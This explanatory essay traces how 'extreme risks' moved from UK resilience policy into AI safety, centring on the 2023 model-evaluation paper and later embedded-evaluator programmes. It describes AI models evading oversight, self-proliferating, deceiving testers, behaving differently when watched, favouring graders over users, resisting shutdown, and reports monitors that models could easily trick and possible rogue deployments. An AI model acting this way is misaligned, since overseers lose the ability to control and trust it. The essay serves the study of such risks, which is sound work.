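# "Extreme risks" as a term in AI safety and UK government policy

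## What did "extreme risk" mean in British policy before 2023?

An "extreme risk" is a danger that could do harm on a very large scale. Before 2023, British peers, officials and researchers used the term mostly for pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and failing infrastructure, though they also included AI. They had been using it for more than two years by May 2023, when Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper on testing AI models for the ability and inclination to do great damage. The term became common in AI safety after that.

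### Basic terms

A risk has a likelihood and a severity. "Extreme" usually describes only the severity, so an event can be extreme but very improbable. Anyone who defines the term must either set a severity threshold, which is the amount of harm that counts as extreme, or leave it vague.

Researchers who study the largest dangers use two older categories, global catastrophic risks and existential risks. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to Parliament by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described global catastrophic risks as those that could bring significant loss of life or value across the globe. The field has no settled threshold for these, but key works use the death of a tenth of humanity or, on lower thresholds, more than 10 million deaths. Existential risks threaten human extinction, or the permanent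 and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The Black Death counts as a global catastrophe, but no past event counts as an existential one, because an existential catastrophe allows no meaningful recovery.

The AI literature adds its own terms. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Model evaluation means testing a model's properties empirically, for instance whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Misuse is harm that a model causes because a person directs it to. Misalignment leads to harm when a model behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended.

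### The Lords inquiry

In October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee to examine "disruptive national hazards". In its call for evidence that December, the committee asked which extreme risks the UK faced and what witnesses understood the term to mean. It received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, according to its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

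The government keeps a classified list of the gravest dangers to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment, which had about 130 entries in 2019. For each entry, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a judgement that falls between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. They then score its impact, and its likelihood over the next two years, from one to five, with each extra point representing a tenfold increase. This procedure suits floods better than rare disasters, because the very worst outcomes fall outside the scenario and dangers that build over decades look small when assessed over only two years. In 2017, three years before Covid-19, the public version of the list put the toll of an emerging infectious disease at up to 100 deaths.

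CSER told the committee that "extreme risks" meant global catastrophic risks and existential risks together. Avin and colleagues contrasted these with "more regularly occurring events such as floods, earthquakes or terrorist attacks", and asked the committee to make sure that any government assessment could handle both kinds. They grouped global catastrophic and existential risks because they considered both complex and unprecedented, and therefore hard to assess. This is slightly loose, since the same submission called global catastrophes "certainly not unprecedented". They also warned against working through a list of hazards one at a time. They argued that understanding how a disease becomes a catastrophe requires asking which critical system it damages, how it spreads around the world, and why nobody stops it. They discussed AI as one of several technologies, mainly in connection with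 governance, military use and nuclear weapons.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the committee numerical estimates. His *Three lines of defence* put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. The chance was one in ten for unaligned AI, meaning a system whose aims do not match human ones, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord called these "rough personal estimates" and said that other experts would differ. They are judgements that cannot be checked against a series of past cases, but they show why he thought the two-year window mattered. If the danger from AI stayed constant from year to year, a one-in-ten chance over a century would be roughly one in 475 over any two years.

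Ord proposed that government adopt the "three lines of defence" model from private-sector risk management, in which one group owns a risk, another oversees the owners, and an independent body audits both. Eight small units inside departments would own the risks. One, in the business department, would deal with AI. It would have three staff, cost about £260,000 a year, and work on safety research, tracking AI progress and bringing technical experts into government. A unit in the Ministry of Defence would, among other things, keep AI out of nuclear command systems. A deputy national security adviser for extreme risks would supervise the units, and a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government would act as auditor. He estimated that the scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, half for staff and offices and half for carrying out the first recommendations.

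The Future of Humanity Institute reissued the proposal later in 2021 as the first paper in the Extreme Risks Working Papers series. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) replaced the earlier version's deputy national security adviser with a government Chief Risk Officer, and defined extreme risks as high-impact threats with "a potentially global reach".

### A think tank takes up the phrase

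The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent think tank, probably did more than any other organisation to bring this vocabulary into Whitehall. Its stated mission is to transform global resilience to extreme risks. Its founders thought that urgent political business was crowding out long-term problems. They drew on the academic study of global catastrophic and existential risk, private-sector risk management, and some ideas from effective altruism, particularly its search for problems that are important, neglected and tractable.

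In June 2021 *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), a CLTR report, set out recommendations for the government's next twelve months. Its eleven authors came from CLTR, CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. The report defined extreme risks almost as CSER had, as high-impact threats with a global reach, including both global catastrophic and existential risks, and repeated CSER's contrast with floods, earthquakes and terrorist attacks almost word for word. It kept the threshold of a tenth of humanity as a "rough sense of scale" but dropped the lower figure of 10 million deaths. It did not apply the threshold strictly, since it referred to "the next extreme risk event" after Covid-19, implying that the pandemic had been one, though it killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

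The report gave AI far more room than the CSER submission had. Ord and colleagues chose biosecurity and AI as their two main subjects because climate change and nuclear security, the best-known extreme risks, already had much more attention from policymakers. Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Jade Leung of OpenAI (also a CLTR board member) and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI contributed the AI section. They sorted the dangers into three groups:

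- misuse, such as synthetic video made for political disruption;
- accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended;
- structural risks, which arise as widespread use of AI changes political, social and economic arrangements, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies and states.

They argued that the AI of 2021 could already "lead or contribute to" extreme risks, and that a human-level system out of line with human values would be an extreme risk in itself. The second claim fits the report's definition easily, but the first is harder to reconcile with it because the examples include a self-driving car collision and the entrenchment of past discrimination. These are real harms, but either would lead to a global catastrophe only through several further steps, which the section does not describe. Shevlane and colleagues later tied the term to general-purpose models and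 to harm on an extremely large scale.

The recommendations were more about state capacity than about testing particular models. They included £600,000 a year for tracking AI progress, £1.5 million for a fellowship scheme to bring technical experts into government, and £35 million for computing power that safety researchers and socially useful projects could use for free. The proposal closest to the model evaluation of 2023 was £200,000 a year for stress-testing the security of computer and AI systems throughout their working lives.

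### The committee's broader definition

In December 2021, a House of Lords committee reported that there was "no single accepted definition of extreme risk" and wrote its own. It defined an extreme risk as a high-impact event that would cause "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and compromise the government's strategic objectives. Such an event could occur at global, national or regional level and might cause significant loss of life, loss of value, or serious detriment to society, but the committee set no numerical threshold.

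The committee's definition differs from CSER's most in geographical scope. A solar storm or cyberattack that cut off Britain's power for weeks would meet the committee's definition even if it barely affected other countries, whereas CSER would count it only if it caused a global catastrophe. The committee also sets no numerical threshold, so its definition includes events with far fewer deaths, provided they disrupt many parts of national life.

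The committee added that extreme risks include "chronic" risks that build slowly and may permanently change the global system, such as antimicrobial resistance, melting permafrost and the collapse of ice sheets. CSER had listed catastrophic climate change, so its use of the term could also cover a slow disaster that grew large enough. The committee's wording also covers slow damage that stays national or regional, or otherwise falls short of a global catastrophe.

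The committee knew the narrower usage well. One of its twelve members, Lord Rees, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and another, Lord Browne, was a visiting researcher there. Both had endorsed *Future Proof*. The committee probably used the term more broadly because its remit was national hazards. It wanted much the same government institutions as the researchers who used the narrower definition. It called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government Chief Risk Officer, a post Ord had proposed earlier that year. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a short CSER paper by Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER and Angus Mercer of CLTR, welcomed the committee's work but kept its own definition of extreme risks as threats "with a global reach".

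The government replied on 17 March 2022. It agreed with the "spirit" of the report, accepted many of the recommendations and rejected two, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). Ministers had already set up a new sub-committee of the National Security Council to oversee resilience, and they promised changes to the National Security Risk Assessment after a review that drew on several hundred people. They postponed a decision on the Chief Risk Officer and the new office until other reviews had finished. By the time the Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, the government had appointed a head of resilience. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister discussed the possible failure of the Gulf Stream and shortly afterwards spoke of a "panoply of extreme risks",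 a use of the term that matches or comes close to the committee's wide sense.

### Extreme risks from military AI

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, applied the phrase to AI specifically. It committed the ministry to keeping a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". These words appear in both the executive summary and a section on future security policy, but neither passage defines "extreme". The wording suggests that existential risks are more severe than extreme ones, whereas CSER treated existential risks as one kind of extreme risk.

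The surrounding pages suggest what the ministry had in mind. It worried about new weapons of mass destruction, AI in strategic systems, and conflicts that escalate at machine speed. It also promised that human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". *Future Proof* had gone further and called on the government to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether.

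In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, a commentary that CLTR published the following week, the outside researchers Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues said they had given feedback on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy and that its commitment on extreme and existential risks reflected their recommendations. Their own account makes their influence likely, but it doesn't show who drafted the commitment.

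The commentary is also good evidence that these terms were used loosely. In their summary, Whittlestone and colleagues urged the ministry to set up an advisory panel "specifically focused on extreme risks from AI in defence". At the end, they said the same panel would look for ways to identify and mitigate "catastrophic risks" and would consist of experts in "extreme risks". They gave no sign of meaning two different things. Under CSER's definition the terms differ, because "extreme risks" include existential risks as well as global catastrophic ones, but the difference hardly mattered for a proposal about a committee.

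Four people who did this British work later co-wrote the 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Whittlestone, Anderljung and Leung were the three contributors to the AI section of *Future Proof*. Whittlestone, who had moved from CSER to CLTR by June 2022, and Shahar Avin of CSER both worked on the CSER evidence, and they and Anderljung worked on the defence commentary. All four plainly knew the resilience sense of "extreme risk". But the 2023 paper had many other authors, including a lead author at Google DeepMind, and the overlap does not show who proposed the word "extreme" for its title, or why.

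## What does "Model evaluation for extreme risks" count as extreme, and how would it detect the danger?

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test a general-purpose AI model's capabilities and inclinations, and use the results to decide whether and how to train and release it. Of the paper's 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI (Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo) and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel). The others were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Whittlestone of CLTR, Avin of Cambridge, Noam Kolt of Toronto, Divya Siddarth of Oxford and the Collective Intelligence Project, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute. Staff of three leading AI companies had jointly set out what such companies should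 test for, which probably helped the term "extreme risks" to spread.

### The definition

Shevlane and colleagues called a risk extreme if the harm would be enormous, "even relative to the scale of deployment". They did not explain that qualification. The most likely reading is that a product's popularity alone should not make its risks extreme. For example, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will give many of them slightly bad advice. The total harm may be large, but no larger than one would expect from so much use.

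In "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a risk can count as extreme because of the scale of its impact or because it disrupts the social and political order. The paper's examples of scale are tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, but it sets no exact cut-off. Its examples of disruption are the outbreak of war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments and other human-led organisations. It gives no figures for disruption, and an erosion of public discourse serious enough to count is much harder to identify than the outbreak of a war.

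The figures are far below the thresholds for a global catastrophe in CSER's evidence to Parliament. A disaster that killed 50,000 people in one country would count as extreme under Shevlane and colleagues' definition, but would be far too small to count as a global catastrophe under CSER's.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" cites a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers to show that researchers took very large dangers seriously. In the survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that AI would cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It also concerns a much larger disaster than the paper's own figures describe.

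### From capability to harm

AI models acquire their abilities in training, including some that nobody wanted or predicted, and current methods for steering this process are imperfect. People could misuse a harmful ability, or a misaligned model could use it to cause harm. But extreme harm is hard to cause, and even well-resourced terrorist groups that attempt it often fail. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" therefore proposes two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could cause or contribute to extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to.

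"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete. In DeepMind's accompanying post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, Shevlane (2023) described such capabilities as ones that could be used to threaten security, exert influence or evade oversight. Seven of the nine fit under those headings, though deception would fit under two. The remaining two capabilities mostly make the others more effective.

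- Threatening security: cyber-offence, which means finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and weapons acquisition, which includes helping to build new weapons.
- Exerting influence: persuasion and manipulation, and political strategy, the planning that an actor needs to gain and use political power.
- Evading oversight: deception; situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is in training, under test or in use; and self-proliferation, which includes escaping from its computing environment and earning money to run other AI systems.
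- Strengthening the rest: long-horizon planning, and AI development, which covers building new AI systems and improving existing ones.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" uses "extreme" to describe outcomes and "dangerous" to describe capabilities that could help bring them about. A very persuasive model, for example, may cause only minor harm, such as unwise purchases. The paper expected the riskiest cases to combine several dangerous capabilities.

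"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its combined capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. For example, a hypothetical model might be able to find unknown flaws in the software behind electricity networks, plan an intrusion lasting weeks and avoid detection. If analysts concluded that an attacker could use it to black out several large cities for long enough to cause $200 billion of damage, the model would count as highly dangerous, even if nobody had used it in an attack and it had refused every harmful request in testing. To release it, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model would behave as intended.

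Suppose a weaker model finds the same flaws but loses track of long plans. It still has a dangerous capability, but whether it is highly dangerous depends on who could make up for its weakness. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" recognises that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing ability. A gang of experienced hackers might make up for this model's poor planning. But a hostile state could supply nearly everything itself, and the rule is vague here because the paper gives no measure of how much the model must contribute.

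### Testing for inclination

Alignment evaluations test for behaviors such as pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave the model, seeking power, resisting shutdown, or colluding with other AI systems against people. They also test whether the model resists malicious users who try to use its dangerous capabilities.

Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build. If a model says it does not object to being shut down, testers learn little about what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. The paper therefore recommended testing models in a very wide range of settings, including "honeypots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave. It also recommended examining a model's internal workings, since behaviour alone could mislead.

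Some tests of both kinds existed by 2023. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had checked GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. VentureBeat reported that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran alignment evaluations on each other's models, often through long simulated exchanges about difficult or high-stakes situations.

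### What the results were meant to change

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes using evaluation results in decisions about training, deployment, transparency and security. Before training a frontier model, a developer would look for warning signs in weaker models and try to forecast the new model's results. It would then test the new model at intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, the developer would have grounds to delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model instead.

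Before release, the developer would assess whether deployment was safe and what safeguards it needed. It would release the model on a small scale first and widen access as evidence of safety accumulated. Testing would continue after release, because users find new applications and developers update their models. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" says that even internal uses, such as coding assistants for a company's own AI researchers, might require tests beforehand.

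"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers report alarming results to one another and to regulators, share risk assessments before release, publish scientific findings, and demonstrate worrying behaviour to policymakers and the public. Its security proposals treated the model itself as a possible threat, alongside insiders and outside attackers. Developers would restrict the model's network access, monitor it closely and be able to disable it quickly.

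"Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that policymakers track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment at the frontier, perhaps through formal reporting, and invest in outside evaluators. It also recommends that governments require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models and of developers' own risk assessments, and that regulation make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. This last recommendation demands the most of governments, and a regulator that adopted it would have to decide where "extreme" begins, since the paper gives only illustrative figures.

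### Extreme harms outside the tests

Shevlane and colleagues limited their scheme to misuse and misalignment. They left out structural risks, although three of them had helped to write about those risks in *Future Proof* two years earlier. Their reason was that such risks depend so much on social, political and economic forces outside the model that testing the model reveals less about them.

That is a good reason for limiting the method, but two of the paper's own examples of extreme harm, eroded public discourse and widespread disempowerment, could easily arise structurally, without malice on anyone's part or misbehaviour by any model. For example, public debate could deteriorate badly because a government used a persuasive model to flood social media with propaganda. This would be misuse, which is within the paper's scope, and tests of persuasion could give some warning. Public debate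 could deteriorate just as badly if millions of people started to get their news from chatbots and newspapers closed, but this would fall outside the paper's scope.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" is consistent in its terms, because "extreme" describes outcomes while "misuse" and "misalignment" describe causes. Still, a model could pass every test in the scheme and contribute to an outcome that the paper calls extreme. Shevlane conceded in the accompanying post that some risks "could slip through the net" for this reason, and called for other risk assessment tools alongside evaluation. But the paper has no method for detecting extreme harm that comes about structurally, which may be the likelier route to disempowerment.

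"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also excluded harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, on the grounds that existing kinds of test, such as those for accuracy and robustness, suit this problem best. This reasoning works for most products, but a model that misread radar data in a nuclear warning system could cause extreme harm through error alone, and the paper noted that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted risks on this scale.

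### What evaluations can miss

Shevlane and colleagues list six limitations of model evaluation, though they introduce them as "five limitations". Two of these are that a model's effects depend on the world around it and that nobody can foresee every route to disaster, so testers may never think to look for some dangers. Anthropic made a similar point after it and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, saying that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for evaluations.

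In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator that grew out of ARC Evals, ran a pilot exercise on misalignment risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", according to 80,000 Hours' summary, *Landmark new METR report* (2026). A rogue deployment is one in which AI agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. A METR tester working inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored, and monitoring systems that a model could easily trick. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed these weaknesses in the company's defences. The tester also found that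 the models were too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage yet, though that finding is from spring 2026 and models have improved since.

Evaluations can also miss hidden capabilities. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. Some abilities emerge only in larger models, so tests on small ones may not predict them. Better access to a model helps but does not solve the problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Its measurement on a set of software tasks still depended heavily on how METR handled the results.

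*Model evaluation for extreme risks* also warned that a model aware of its situation could behave well on purpose during a test. Models are now aware enough for this to matter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI which showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. That work also found that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would prefer over what the user had asked for. These findings make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though they do not prove that any model has a hidden plan.

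The paper's rule partly avoids the problem. Because it assumes misuse or misalignment, a developer can classify a model as highly dangerous from its capabilities alone, without trusting any alignment test. But the paper would permit deployment of such a model only with very strong assurance of its alignment, which evaluation awareness makes difficult to obtain.

Detecting the danger also depends on when a model is tested. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Practice had lagged behind the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which recommended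 testing during training and raised the possibility of testing before internal use. But in the blueprint in DeepMind's post, only the developer's own staff tested the model during training, and outsiders came in just before release, much later than Apollo wants.

The last limitation is overtrust, the danger that people put too much faith in test results and release a risky model. Developers could make this worse by training models, accidentally or deliberately, to pass the tests. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" compares deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A published evaluation may also be less independent than it looks. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

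### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2023, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" called the system of external evaluation and audit "under-developed". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also published little research on safety evaluations. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 relevant safety papers from the three companies between January 2022 and July 2024, of which nine were mainly about safety evaluations. Their count could not include unpublished work.

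Outside scrutiny has grown considerably since then. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report about the "catastrophic risk" of a model automating research and development. The review is close to the outside critique of risk assessments that Shevlane and colleagues had proposed, though they used the term "extreme risks".

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it could not veto METR's publications but could require redactions in narrow, predefined categories.

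A METR report published later, on 5 November, is relevant to AI development, one of the nine dangerous capabilities. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

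Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that sharing results could push competitors to rush, and suggested that developers report alignment problems to one another promptly but disclose capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold. Limiting disclosure in this way might protect safety better than full openness, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

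OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, according to OpenAI's text as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
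- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

These projects focus on alignment and safeguards, which Shevlane and colleagues had expected to be hardest to evaluate. The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also spoke of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).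 Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

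## How far has the UK government used the phrase about AI?

The government has used the phrase very little, judging by the papers that set out its approach. It published four long documents about frontier AI in October and November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The phrase "extreme risks" appears in only one of them, in a footnote citing the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Officials worried about many of the same dangers as those researchers and proposed similar ways to test for them, but they wrote of "dangerous capabilities", "catastrophic" consequences or simply "risks". The Ministry of Defence had already applied the word "extreme" to AI in 2022.

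Only one of the four documents, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a statement of policy. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented it to Parliament. The other three carry disclaimers. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the government's list of possible safety practices for AI companies, "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". *Frontier AI*, a government discussion paper on capabilities and risks, "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). Its annex by the Government Office for Science, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, has "Not a statement of government policy" printed under the title.

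| Document | "Extreme" | "Catastrophic" | "Existential" | "Dangerous capabilities" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* | Never | Once, about losing control of AI | Once, about AI's "existential upsides" | Never |
| *Emerging processes* | Once, about threats that could justify withdrawing a model | Once, as a subject that evaluators should know about | Never | Often, with a definition |
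| *Frontier AI* | Only in the title of a cited paper | About losing control of AI | Only in titles of cited works | In passing, with no definition |
| *Annex A* | Once, about automation's effect on jobs | About runaway AI, and alongside "existential" | Often, with a definition | In passing, with no definition |

### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, do safety research, and share information between companies, governments and the public.

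*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes cautious claims about the worst outcomes. It attributes to "some experts" the concern that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". In her foreword, Donelan called the existence of some risks "contentious and polarising", then quoted the mathematician I. J. Good's remark that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously.

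The Institute's plans for testing are much closer to those of Shevlane and colleagues than its vocabulary is. It set four priorities for its early evaluations:

- capabilities that could help malicious people, including cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation and weapons acquisition;
- effects on society, such as biased outputs, loss of privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy;
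- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously, adapt to human attempts to intervene, and help to create more powerful AI.

Six of the nine dangerous capabilities in the 2023 paper have a close counterpart here: cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion, deception, self-proliferation and AI development. The other three are political strategy, long-horizon planning and situational awareness. Leaving out situational awareness matters most, because that capability can undermine the other tests.

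The Institute's remit was also wider than the 2023 paper's. Shevlane and colleagues considered only general-purpose models, whereas the Institute could also examine narrow systems with high potential for harm, which could include a tool that only designs proteins. Bias and privacy problems would rarely, if ever, cause harm on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

A bad test result had much weaker consequences than Shevlane and colleagues had proposed. They wanted results to govern training and release, but the Institute was not a regulator. It would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, and it depended on companies' pledges to give it access to their models. Britain did not regulate the development of frontier AI in 2023, preferring to have existing regulators oversee its use. This may partly explain why the word "extreme" is missing, since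 the government was not forbidding anything on the grounds that a risk was extreme.

### How the government defined dangerous capabilities

The government published *Emerging processes* on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit. It had asked frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and readers could compare those policies with the document. *Emerging processes* defines dangerous capabilities as abilities that could "cause significant harm due to intentional misuse or accident".

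"Significant" is a far lower threshold than "extreme". The government suggested, for example, that a company might aim not to deploy a system that significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. A model that helped criminals steal £50 million from pensioners could easily have a dangerous capability in this sense. Under the 2023 paper's illustrative figures, the losses would have to be thousands of times larger to count as extreme.

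*Emerging processes* nevertheless recommends a method very similar to the 2023 paper's, with tests at the same stages, from before training until after deployment. Outside evaluators would have enough time, permission to fine-tune the model, and access to versions without safety mitigations. Companies would set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if a model crossed one before the agreed protections were in place.

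The document also separates dangerous capabilities from "controllability issues", meaning a model's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. A footnote gives "alignment" as another name for controllability. Shevlane and colleagues drew nearly the same division between capability and alignment evaluations, but the government blurs it by using autonomous replication as its example of a controllability issue. Shevlane and colleagues classed autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and run there, as a capability.

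The one use of "extreme" is in advice on misuse. The government advised companies to be ready to return to an earlier version of a model, or withdraw it, in "situations of extreme threat or consistent misuse". It did not define an extreme threat. In its advice on risk assessment, the government told companies to consider "low-probability risks of severe harm". This is closer to how Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme" in the 2023 paper, because "severe" describes the size of the harm separately from its likelihood.

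### Catastrophe as loss of control

The discussion paper sorts the dangers of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its main text uses "catastrophic" only under loss of control, not for biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, which come under misuse. On those, the paper mostly discusses how AI might lower the barriers to an attack. Shevlane and colleagues, by contrast, applied "extreme" to both misuse and misalignment.

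The paper reports disagreement even about loss of control. Many experts thought it very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility that could be permanent. The paper says AI would need to gain, or be given, control over systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial ones, before the risk could be catastrophic. It also describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits, which is very different from a risk of mass death.

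*Frontier AI* cites *Model evaluation for extreme risks* once among its 279 footnotes. It cites the section on limitations and hazards to support the point that models will meet situations that earlier evaluations did not cover. The government's document does not cite the paper for its definition of extreme risk or its list of dangerous capabilities.

The annex discusses existential risk much more openly. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts and defined existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse". This is looser than the definition CSER gave Parliament, because a society can collapse and later recover. The office concluded there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, a weak claim that is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

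The annex's summary adds that many experts considered such a threat "highly unlikely". The annex also reproduces the government's standard probability scale, in which "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and "remote chance" means 0–5%. The experts probably meant something much lower than 10–20%, since the body of the annex describes their view as "very low likelihood".

The office then named five capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely:

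- agency and autonomy;
- evading shutdown or oversight, including by self-replication;
- cooperating with other highly capable AI systems;
- situational awareness, particularly if it led a model to behave differently in training and in use;
- self-improvement.

Most of these appear in some form in the 2023 paper, either among its dangerous capabilities or the behaviours that its alignment evaluations test for. The annex includes situational awareness, which is in the paper but missing from the Institute's list of priorities. In one of the annex's five scenarios for 2030, evaluators cannot tell whether a very capable system is concealing something because it knows that they are testing it.

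The annex also covers dangers that Shevlane and colleagues left out. It describes three possible routes to catastrophe. In the first, a misaligned system escapes correction. In the second, competition leaves several key systems controlled by one company's model, or by other models built on it, and those systems then fail. In the third, people gradually hand critical systems over to AI they do not fully understand, until they can no longer do without it. The third route is largely a structural risk, and the second is partly one. The annex's broader list of future risks also includes poor performance at a model's intended task, which the 2023 paper excluded. In this respect the government's account of the worst outcomes was more complete, although the government offered no tests for the structural ones.

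### Ministers and the Bletchley Declaration

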